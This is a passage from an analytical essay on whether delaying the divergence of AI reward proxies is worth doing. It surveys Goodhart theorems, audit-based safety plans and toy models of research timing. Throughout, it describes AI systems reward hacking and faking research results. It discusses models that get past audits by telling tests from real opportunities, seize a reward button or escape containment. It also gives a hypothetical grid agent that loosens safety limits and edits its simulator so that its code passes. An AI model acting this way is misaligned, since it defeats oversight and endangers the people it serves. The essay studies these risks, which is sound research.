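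Someone who accepts that patches eventually fail can still ask at what level of capability they fail. Suppose, on the same invented scale as before, that AI systems can take over capabilities research at 50 but alignment research only at 70.

If patches fail at 80, AI systems have been able to work on alignment for some time, which gives the plan to hand them the problem a buffer. If patches fail at 40, people are still doing the research themselves. An AI that fakes its results is a poor researcher, so a company that wants to automate its research has a commercial reason to solve the problem first. A failure at 60 is the dangerous outcome, because by then AI systems are building more capable successors but can't yet do the alignment research needed to keep those successors under control.

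A longer delay isn't always better. A remedy that moves the failure from 40 to 60 replaces a useful early warning with the worst case. The same remedy would be valuable if it moved the failure from 60 to 80.

The danger depends on the gap between 50 and 70, and there is a plausible reason to expect one. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that companies can ultimately check capability research against revenue or, later, the world's production of chips and electricity, but have to check alignment research using human judgment, which may be wrong. People can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable and try again. The commenter concludes that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research.

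It is also uncertain whether an early failure would force anyone to find a real solution. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader imagines a company with a million AI researchers working on better AI. They write papers that look good but are wrong, and code that earns its reward but doesn't work. Each fix fails because the AIs are still rewarded for pleasing the grader, so capability stops improving until someone solves reward hacking properly. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, but it didn't face this problem, because it is easy to write game rules that leave no way to fake a win.

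Byrnes thinks companies could get around this with a reward button that users press only when they are sure they won't regret it. For example, an AI told to earn a billion dollars would get its reward only once the money was in the bank and the user had checked how the AI earned it. The AI would have to learn from infrequent rewards, but he expects developers to solve that problem on the way to human-level AI anyway. The arrangement would work until the AI could seize the button, and keeping the button in a well-guarded bunker would delay that.

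He doesn't think the button would produce good alignment research. The AI would learn to convince its judges, and the long disagreements in the field show that people can believe wrong arguments about alignment. He describes the bunker as a way to delay catastrophe, "allowing more money to be made in the meantime". If he is right, companies will fix early failures only well enough to sell their products, which could push the real failure into the dangerous range.

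So far, the evidence supports Byrnes on this point. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) reports that reward hacking has become worse and more sophisticated as developers scaled up reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Capability has also kept growing, so reward hacking has not yet been the barrier that the optimistic story depends on.

### Two feedback loops

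In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes the same problem in terms of two competing feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable systems, which speed up the work further. In the safety loop, people use safe AI systems at one level of capability to make systems at the next level safe. If alignment is fairly hard and only capability research benefits from AI labor, he expects disaster unless people hold development back a great deal.

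The safety loop includes more than alignment research. AI systems could write software with proofs that it is secure, or watch for other AI systems that have escaped control. They could help governments verify an agreement to slow down. They could also forecast risks, which is relatively easy to train them to do because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Some of this work would make the proxy's failure less dangerous without changing the proxy.

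The safety loop can keep up in two ways, by making systems safe faster than capability grows or by helping people slow capability down. But slowing down has a drawback, because if people stop making AI more capable, the safety loop also stops getting better AI labor.

Carlsmith therefore looks for what he calls a sweet spot. In this range of capability, AI systems can radically improve safety, if people manage to get that work out of them, but cannot disempower humanity given the precautions in place. Better precautions extend the range. For example, tighter security may contain a system that could escape from a poorly guarded data center, and AI systems can help improve that security.

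Time is worth more inside this range than before it. Suppose governments can pause development for only one year, and AI systems inside the range let researchers do five years' work in that time. Pausing inside the range would then allow five times as much safety research as pausing before it. Waiting until after the range to pause would be riskier, because the systems helping with the research could then take over. So a remedy that works until the end of the range is worth much more than one that fails just before AI becomes useful.

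Carlsmith isn't sure anyone will be able to use such a range. AI systems might become able to disempower humanity before they can help enough with safety. The range might exist but be so narrow that developers pass through it almost immediately because of the capability loop. Developers might also fail to get useful safety work from the systems, or not realize they are in the range.

He also doubts that people should save their pause for later. The calculation above assumes a fixed amount of restraint, but an early pause could make later ones easier by giving governments practice and building the necessary institutions. He thinks people are right to distrust a plan to race ahead and slow down at the last moment, partly because racing creates momentum.

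John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the essay's categories describe the debate about AI better than they describe future AI systems. He accepts a single scale of capability as a simplification, but notes that each developer has its own level of capability and its own limit on what it can handle safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. The limit also depends on whether it means what a company could handle if it made no mistakes or what it would handle in practice. Carlsmith replied that he had noted several of these complications in an earlier essay and had chosen a simpler picture.

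Wentworth's objection matters for any remedy that only delays the divergence. If the most careful company uses a remedy that works for two more generations, it is still not protected from a competitor that trains an equally capable system without it. The time available lasts only until one developer's protection fails badly enough to harm everyone.

Carlsmith also doesn't expect precautions alone to work all the way up to superintelligence, though he doesn't rule it out. Past the range, AI systems would be able to take over, and people would be relying on them to choose not to. So researchers would have to use the time inside the range to learn how to shape what AI systems want.

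### Catching misalignment without solving it

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a way to do this with the first systems that match human experts in at least some important fields. Developers train a model by ordinary methods and audit it several times during training. In each audit, they look for signs of misalignment inside the network, try to provoke bad behavior, and prompt the model outside its usual role as an assistant.

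If an audit finds a warning sign, developers look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training, change something and try again. Sometimes they may only need to redesign one reward or remove a batch of badly labeled data. They keep monitoring the model after release and repeat this process if they find a serious warning sign. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks so difficult.

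The strategy assumes that this process will produce a model with no warning signs after fairly few attempts, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety because it doesn't expect alignment theory to be good enough in time. It also thinks competition makes it unsafe to count on developers waiting for better theory.

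The case for the strategy depends on whether audits can detect misalignment. To get past half a dozen good audits, a model would have to plan harm without revealing it in its internal representations or written reasoning. It would also have to distinguish real opportunities from tests, without being much more capable than the people checking it. Anthropic reported seeing essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. But misalignment that no test could catch might also have gone unnoticed after release, which weakens this evidence.

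Repeated attempts create a further problem. Let p be the chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model, and m the chance that such a model passes every audit. If aligned models always pass, the probability that a model that has passed is misaligned is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose there are six independent audits, each of which misses half of all misaligned models. Then m is 1/64. If half of all attempts produce misaligned models, about 1.5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 99% of attempts do, the figure rises to 61%. A long series of failures before a success is a bad sign because it suggests that p is high.

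The value of m can rise too. When developers change the training until a warning disappears, they may be selecting for models that the audits can't catch. Anthropic thinks developers could plausibly repeat this process thousands of times without much harm if they have a full set of excellent audits, but with only two or three, even a handful of repetitions could fail. The audits may also share a weakness, like the seven keys in MIRI's example. A model that recognizes when it is being tested might get past several at once.

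Researchers can look for weaknesses in their audits by building a deliberately misaligned model and trying to get it through them. If the model passes, the audits need work, but catching it is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

Anthropic doesn't expect the strategy to work indefinitely. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might evade the audits in ways no human tester would think of, and existing training methods might no longer produce an aligned model at all. Anthropic argues that by then, developers should have human-level AI researchers to help find better methods. The strategy would immediately fail Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, but its defenders would answer that it only has to work up to the level at which AI systems can take over much of the safety research.

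Even that could take longer than competition allows. The audits might show that alignment requires huge amounts of computing power or data, or that each correction means discarding much of an expensive training run. Developers would then need enough protection from competition to take that time.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* similarly defends giving AI systems things they may want when doing so costs developers very little. If a system wants a high score, for example, developers can give it one. The essay acknowledges that this won't be enough once systems with unintended goals are vastly more powerful than humanity.

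### What has to arrive before the delay ends

The required delay is much shorter if the first goal is modest. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith focuses on building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term inspired by the alignment researcher Jan Leike for AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human researchers. Developers would have to align a system at roughly human level, run many copies of it, and use the copies' work to align the next system, but they would not have to know how to align a superintelligence before the delay ended.

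Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, object that developers need to solve alignment before they can safely and effectively use AI systems to work on it. They complain that people who propose such plans assume a solution will appear along the way but never explain how.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests starting with work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. AI systems could do much of this work, and the results could help people automate the conceptual research that is harder to check. He thinks there is "a real shot" at doing this safely. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that AI systems doing the research could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments, even if they aren't trying to sabotage the work. Developers might then end the delay because they wrongly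 believed the better method had arrived.

As of early 2024, according to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders favored enhancing human intelligence, for example by uploading minds to computers, and leaving alignment to the enhanced researchers. They thought people should not attempt to solve it at humanity's current level of cognitive ability. Enhancement would probably take long enough to require a long pause in AI development.

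## Whether divergence can be prevented at all

Delaying divergence is second best only if developers could instead have a proxy that never diverges. Several theorems address whether they could, and most give reason to doubt it when developers choose a proxy once and then optimize it without limit. However, each theorem rests on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

### What happens to the goods a proxy omits

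*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves the theorem behind the margin-of-error argument. In its model, a robot changes the world step by step until it can raise its proxy no further. If this process converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could still raise the proxy at that attribute's expense.

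In the paper's example of a recommendation algorithm, the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The true value is the sum of all four, but the proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. The figures below are invented and are based on the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
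|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Partway | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The loss here is modest because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives compactness as the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, compactness means that nobody can trade one attribute for another forever while staying within the budget and keeping the true value above some fixed level.

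In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In one of his examples, a person cares equally about happiness and beauty, but a robot maximizes only happiness. If the person starts with 2 units of each, the robot ends at about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Compactness holds, yet the total rises from 4 to about 4.25 because there was little beauty to lose. If the person starts with 3 units of each, the same robot lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25. Compactness also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, but a proxy can still do harm in such a world.

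Neth's replacement applies when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and any achievable world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's, however good the rest of it was. Completely optimizing the proxy must then leave people worse off than they started. The result otherwise requires only that people can rank possible worlds, and it is easy to think of attributes that qualify, such as breathable air.

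In the model from *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a world that wastes part of its budget can improve in every respect at once. The model therefore allows improvements without tradeoffs, such as moving to your bed after sleeping on the floor for no reason, although a commenter objects that it seems to rule them out. The problem begins when the robot has used up the slack and can improve one thing only by making another worse.

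A better objection is that these results describe only the end of the process. As Neth points out, they give no rate of divergence, so a proxy could serve people well for a long time before it fails. They also assume that the robot can carry out any trade the budget allows, which weaker systems can't do.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

If omissions cause the divergence, developers might hope to prevent it by leaving less out of the proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy would need to be safe. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how an agent brings them about. A designer can use such an objective to reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. In their model, the designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns how the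 world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

Marklund and colleagues use two benchmarks to distinguish catastrophic performance from merely disappointing performance. The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of the designer's preferences. An untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, achieves roughly this value. The primordial value is the best expected result when a highly capable agent with full knowledge of the world optimizes a goal that carries no information about what the designer wants. Such an agent might rearrange everything to satisfy a goal defined by a randomly initialized neural network. They expect the primordial value to be far lower than the contemporary value, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between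 the two.

For example, a utility company has an agent maintain the software for a power grid, using a proxy that rewards fewer outages and more passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted.

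Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about the designer's true preferences if performance is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

Attainability is a capable agent's chance of bringing about an outcome if it tries, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be. The outcome used is the one with the highest average. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. The first lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits.

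A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, one for each situation the agent might face. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer has to choose the proxy before knowing which. The agent will pick the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group, so the proxy needs to rank a good outcome first in every group. If one outcome in a thousand is good, getting the top one right half the time takes at least 4 bits per group, or about 4,000 bits in all.

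Marklund and colleagues argue that a realistic plan would be impossibly long. For the software agent, an outcome is the entire record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest specifying one safe record might take terabytes, and a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of such records.

These estimates depend heavily on the inputs. With D at 4 bits and an attainability of one in a billion, the minimum is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A human comparison of two outputs supplies at most one bit, so this would take some 60,000 times as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues collected. But reward models also draw on the human text that the underlying language model learned from, which carries a great deal of information about what people value. D also grows slowly as the second figure shrinks. Cutting that figure from 0.001 to one in a million raises D only to about 9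 bits. For D to reach a terabyte, the figure would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point, which is plausible only if nearly every outcome counts as worthless noise.

The theorem also assumes that the designer's verdict on one outcome carries no information about any other. But someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will object to one on Tuesday. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes into clusters, where verdicts are identical within a cluster and independent between clusters. The formula is the same except that it uses the attainability of a whole cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

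That is doubtful for broad clusters. A capable agent could almost always find some way to keep the grid running within its safety limits, even though it could not produce one particular sequence of log entries. If a cluster is attainable nine times out of ten, the minimum in the example falls to between 4 and 5 bits. But the theorem gives only a minimum. A proxy trained on plenty of data can still be wrong about a cluster the agent can reach, and a strong optimizer will search for those clusters.

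The most important assumption for the debate about delay is that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the world. In the example with 1,000 groups, a designer who could wait to see which group was attainable would need at least 4 bits instead of 4,000. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that updating the proxy should help, since the designer could react to what the agent does and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. They leave open when this would be enough to avert catastrophe, and whether the theorems have much bearing on today's typical systems, which developers train for a limited time and then freeze. A frozen model doesn't explicitly optimize an objective, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did.

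### A limit that leaves something useful

A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. The agent now starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from it. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, at some level of optimization pressure, lets the agent do better than the contemporary value. The theorem requires only that some policies that looked equally good in advance may in fact be better than others.

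To see why, suppose there are two such policies and the proxy identifies the better one 51% of the time. Leaning slightly toward the policy the proxy ranks higher is then slightly better than tossing a coin. A weak proxy is useful for choosing among harmless options, but it becomes dangerous when the agent can search far beyond them.

This gives defenders of delay a theoretical basis for working within a limit, but the theorem guarantees only that a suitable level of pressure exists. It doesn't show how to find that level or how wide the safe range is, and the improvement could be tiny. The contemporary value is also a low standard, since an untrained robot lying on the floor meets it. Carlsmith's sweet spot would require systems that remain safe while contributing a lot to safety research, and the theorem doesn't imply that a limited agent could do that.

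### A new definition of catastrophe

Later in 2026, the same researchers proposed different benchmarks in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The baseline value is how well things go if the designer deploys no agent. They compare it with the orthogonal value, which is how well things go in a world that develops without any relation to human preferences. Formally, this world follows a random sequence of states that is independent of those preferences and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

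Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks, illustrates this. If a player has spent a long time building a city, replacing the world with randomly chosen blocks or nothing but air would be a catastrophe because the city would be gone, although the player might consider a city of giant spiders even worse. The degree of catastrophe is the share of the drop from baseline to orthogonal value that the agent causes. In a small grid world where the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that scores 3.9 has caused about half of that drop. A robot that knocks over a vase makes things only slightly worse than the baseline.

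Marklund and colleagues say they first defined catastrophe by what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They used this definition in an early version of their previous paper, but came to see it as a problem because it relies on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. Changing the definition doesn't affect the inequality in that paper's first theorem. But anyone who wants to show that a badly specified objective leads to catastrophe must now argue that optimizing an unrelated goal would destroy what people have built, rather than getting this from the definition.

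The new paper also gives a reason to question the earlier theorems' assumption that the outcomes an agent can attain are independent of what people want. People want oxygen and live on a planet that has it, because they evolved there. An agent that starts on such a planet can reach outcomes with oxygen more easily than it otherwise could.

Other researchers require a worse outcome before they call it a catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which an agent with catastrophic values can get through an imperfect alignment method, and it uses "catastrophic" without a qualifier only for the worst possible performance. Marklund and colleagues think this definition fits a malicious agent better than a careless one.

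### When strong optimization stays safe

In theory, some imperfect proxies still work under unlimited optimization. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is light-tailed if extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if they become rarer more slowly, so a huge error remains plausible.

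If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, a policy can reach a very high score with the smallest KL penalty by combining a fairly large error with a fairly high true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper bound, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, so the divergence never occurs.

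With heavy-tailed errors, even a strict limit on drift may fail to prevent divergence. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t², so that one output in a trillion scores above a million. A model could produce such outputs once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average score would rise by at least 10 points, but its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.00015 nats. A limit on drift stops training from making a rare behavior common, but these outputs can raise the average score substantially while remaining rare. Kwa and colleagues caution that training would not necessarily find such a policy.

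They also tested two open-source reward models. The scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a language model, and less clearly so on random strings of tokens. When they searched for inputs with unusually high scores, they found only slightly higher ones, on text the language model would almost never produce. Using the best such input 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by roughly 0.02. This suggests the errors are light-tailed, though future sources of reward may differ.

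Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose that half of all research plans are good, worth +1, and evaluators score them exactly. The other half are bad, worth −1, and so complicated that evaluators are equally likely to overrate or underrate them by 100 points. The errors average zero for both kinds of plan and never exceed 100 points, but every plan that scores above 10 is bad. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably depend on the true value, and experiments by Gao and colleagues also suggest this. The true reward in those experiments fell under heavy optimization, but it should have kept rising if the reward models' errors had been light-tailed and independent.

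El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimization is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the true value, and adds a benign case in which optimization remains useful. This tends to happen when the true value has a heavier tail than the error.

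It is hard to know which case applies. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can determine the tail of the difference between it and the proxy. Developers therefore can't locate the point of divergence in advance. Maier et al. consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the difference can grow in any direction that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They call for a principled limit on optimization. The default is a judgment, because existing proofs cover only particular families of distributions. The argument for a limit is stronger, because it requires only that developers can't rule out the harmful case.

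### A rule for when to stop

Developers can set such a limit without knowing the true goal if they know roughly how wrong the proxy is. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for this from geometry. They treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. In a finite environment, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction improves both. But when the policy reaches a face, it can only keep improving on the proxy by moving along that face, and this new direction may reduce the true reward.

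Suppose developers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If the path has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's direction, it is at most φ + θ from the true reward's direction. The true reward is certain to rise while this total is below 90 degrees. Developers can't observe the true reward, but they can measure how fast the proxy improves per unit of distance, and that rate falls as φ grows. To keep the total below 90 degrees, they stop when the rate drops below sin θ times its maximum. For θ = 30 degrees, that means stopping when the proxy improves at less than half its maximum rate.

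Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the others, the proxy remained useful even under heavy optimization or had a different problem, though some of the proxies were very close to the true reward. The rule prevented the fall every time. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward might start to decline.

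If the angle between the proxy and the true goal is larger than developers believe, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from how the proxy was learned or from expensive expert judgments. This partly answers Maier and colleagues, since developers can find a safe stopping point without writing down the true goal. But they still need a reliable bound on the proxy's error, and experts can provide one only for behavior they can judge. The proxy also remains exploitable beyond the stopping point, so the rule only delays divergence, and its guarantee holds only if the bound is correct.

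### Limiting, updating or replacing the proxy

These results support Yudkowsky's claim that a strong enough optimizer would break the proxies developers now use. A better reward model helps prevent divergence only if its errors meet conditions that nobody knows how to verify. But the results also weaken the argument that delay is worthless, because developers don't have a fixed proxy that stays safe under unlimited optimization to use instead. Developers who want to avoid divergence have to limit optimization, keep updating the proxy, or stop relying on one.

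Limiting capability means giving up some of what a more capable system could do, and it protects people only while every developer who could cause a catastrophe observes the limit. The most extreme limit is to wait to build strong optimizers, as Yudkowsky recommends. People who defend delay would set the limit higher and use the systems below it. Goldilocks' Law supports them to the extent that a limited system can be better than none, but how high the limit can safely go is still an open question.

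In theory, updating the proxy can work indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a scheme in which people repeatedly measure how much each attribute would add to the true value for a given amount of resources. Each new proxy counts the attributes that would add the most and the least, and the robot holds the others constant. Under compactness, this leads to the best achievable state. In the recommendation example, that state is 5 units of each attribute and a total of 20.

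Neth objects that people who could measure every attribute and its effect on the true value would hardly need a proxy. He finds a looser version more plausible, in which people stop the system when the true value falls, improve the proxy and start again. They then need to know only whether the true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes. The system also has to let them switch it off.

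Finally, developers can judge a system's actions directly, for example by training it to imitate what people do. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues don't cover such objectives. But developers can then no longer reward a system for achieving something they don't know how to do themselves, which rules out much of what people hope to get from superintelligence. This limitation matters less to someone who only wants AI systems that can do alignment research as well as the best human researchers, since there is human work of that quality to imitate.

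## How long a delay must last

A drift limit or a retrained proxy only has to hold until researchers find a method that keeps working as AI systems get stronger. Nobody knows how long that will take, or when developers will train a system that breaks the proxies they have. A toy model shows how these two uncertainties combine. Its inputs are invented, so it can help show which assumptions matter but can't be used as a forecast.

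### A race between two dates

Suppose a proxy will fail disastrously after time F if nobody adds a remedy, the remedy postpones the failure by D, and researchers will find a lasting solution after time S. The remedy changes the outcome only if S falls between F and F + D, and its value is the probability of that. If S is shorter than F, the solution arrives in time without the remedy, and if S is longer than F + D, the failure still happens, but later.

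Suppose researchers have the same chance of finding the solution in every year that they haven't already found it, and an even chance of finding it within five years. The chance that they find it within t years is then

1 − 2^(−t/5)

If the proxy fails after two years, this gives a 24% chance of success. A remedy that delays the failure by two more years raises that to 43%. A 50% chance would require a delay of three years, and a 90% chance would require nearly 15.

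These figures assume that a solution exists. If there may not be one, each has to be multiplied by the probability that there is. If that probability is one half, the figures become 12% without the remedy and 21% with it. The probability should also fall as years pass without a result. After five years of failure, it should have dropped from one half to one third.

Building a remedy also takes researchers away from looking for a solution. If it occupies half of them for the first two years, those years produce only one year's progress, and the chance of success with the remedy is 34% instead of 43%. That is still higher than the 24% chance without the remedy, but a remedy that uses more research time than it adds makes success less likely.

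The model includes no penalty for waiting, although a long delay also postpones whatever good the more capable systems would do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers timing from the perspective of people alive today and leaves how to minimize existential risk for later work.

### Research that has to happen in order

A constant yearly chance suits a discovery that could come from anywhere at any time better than it suits a long research program. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers which kinds of work are worth more when done early and which are worth more later. One of his considerations is serial depth, the number of steps that have to follow one another. Adding people can't shorten such a sequence much, so it has to start early.

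Suppose a solution takes five steps, each of which can start only after the previous one is finished, and the median time to a solution is still five years. Researchers then have only a 4% chance of finishing within two years, because they would have to complete every step quickly. They have a 32% chance of finishing within four years. The two-year remedy now raises their chance of finishing in time by 28 percentage points instead of 18, because they are much more likely to complete the last step in the third or fourth year than in the first two.

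Under the same assumption, a short delay is less likely to be enough. If the proxy would fail after one year and the remedy delays that by another year, the chance of success rises from 0.3% to 4%. With a constant yearly chance, it would rise from 13% to 24%.

Ord also gives reasons both for waiting and for starting early. People see a nearby danger more clearly than a distant one, which favors leaving some of the work until later. Setting the right course, improving one's abilities and building up a field bring benefits over many years, which favors doing them first. He recommended putting more effort into them over the following decade. But he was thinking about work spread over decades, and a delay of two years leaves little time for those benefits to appear.

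### When capability speeds up

So far, D has been a number of calendar years. But a remedy's more direct effect is to raise the failure level, and how many years of delay this adds depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose the remedy raises the failure level by as much as capability would grow in two years at the old pace, but the pace doubles just as the added period begins. The delay then lasts one year instead of two, and the chance of success drops from 43% to 34%. If alignment research also doubles in speed, researchers do two years' work in that one year, and the chance of success is 43% again.

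More generally, if capability speeds up by a factor c and alignment research by a factor a, a remedy worth D years at the old pace gives researchers the equivalent of

D × a / c

years of work. Only the ratio of the two speeds matters. In the table below, the proxy would fail after two years without the remedy, the remedy is worth two years at the old pace, and any change of speed begins after the first two years.

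| Assumption | Success without the remedy | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speed changes | 24% | 43% |
| Capability doubles in speed, alignment research doesn't | 24% | 34% |
| Capability becomes ten times as fast, alignment research doesn't speed up | 24% | 26% |
| Capability doubles in speed, alignment research becomes four times as fast | 24% | 56% |
| Neither changes, but the median time to a solution is 50 years | 3% | 5% |
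| Neither changes, but there is only a 10% chance that a solution exists | 2% | 4% |

People who call delay worthless could have any of three rows in mind. One is the tenfold speed-up of capability, which resembles the very fast takeoff that Christiano found implausible. Another is the 50-year median, which fits the pessimism of MIRI's leaders about unenhanced human researchers. In that row, a two-year remedy looks pointless, but stopping AI development for 50 years would raise the chance of success from 3% to 51%. People who are this pessimistic therefore have a reason to want a very long pause.

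In the last row, the outlook is bad however long the delay, because the chance of success never exceeds 10%. This row also comes close to the case that Cappelen and colleagues describe, where postponing a failure does harm because later failures are worse. If the proxy would fail without a remedy, the remedy has about a 2% chance of averting the failure altogether, so it does more harm than good if the later failure would be more than about 2% worse. In the top row, the same chance is 24%, and the remedy is worth having unless the later failure would be more than about 32% worse.

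The case for delay holds only if alignment research roughly keeps pace with capability, a solution exists, and the median time to find it isn't much longer than the delay. Automated alignment research is supposed to meet the first condition.

### When the solution depends on capability

If people can't find the solution in any reasonable time, but AI systems can once they reach the research level, waiting achieves nothing by itself. If AI systems solve the problem as soon as they reach that level, a remedy helps only if it raises the failure level from below the research level to above it, for example from 40 to 60 when the research level is 50.

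Since nobody knows the research level, suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 100 on that invented scale. Without the remedy, failure comes at 40, and there is a 14% chance that the research level comes first. With the remedy, failure comes at 60, and the chance rises to 43%. Speed determined most of the results in the table, but it doesn't affect these figures, which are the same whether capability takes ten years or ten weeks to get from 40 to 60.

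But AI researchers would also need some time to do the work. Suppose the research level is 50, the failure level is 60, and capability grows by 5 points a year, so it takes two years to go from one level to the other. The missing research would take people ten years, and AI systems above the research level do it ten times as fast, so they need one year. If capability keeps growing by 5 points a year, they finish with a year to spare. If it grows twice as fast, they finish just in time. If it grows four times as fast, they have six months and finish half the research.

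At that speed, a remedy that raises the failure level from 60 to 70 adds the missing six months, even though the failure level was already above the research level. Pausing capability growth for six months at any level between 50 and 60, a range like Carlsmith's sweet spot, does the same.

Whether developers could stop advancing capability depends partly on coordination. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. The company says it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

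A harder problem is that the failure level and the research level may not be independent. Good alignment research involves finding flaws in arguments and noticing what a test fails to measure, and a system that can do this can probably also find the flaws in its own proxy. If the two abilities are nearly the same, remedies will probably fail at about the time AI systems become useful for the research. The capability-driven case therefore needs a remedy that separates the two levels, for example by denying a system the chance to act on flaws it can find.

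Most people who defend delay probably have a mixture of both models in mind, in which human researchers make some progress every year and AI systems multiply that progress as they improve. Speed then matters again, and so does when AI systems begin to help. If they start to speed up capability research a year before they can speed up alignment research, the delay is least useful during that year.

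### How fast capability is growing

The doubling in the table closely matches a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline rate. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic stated in a securities filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

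Five days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

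The factor of two deserves some caution. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Success on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

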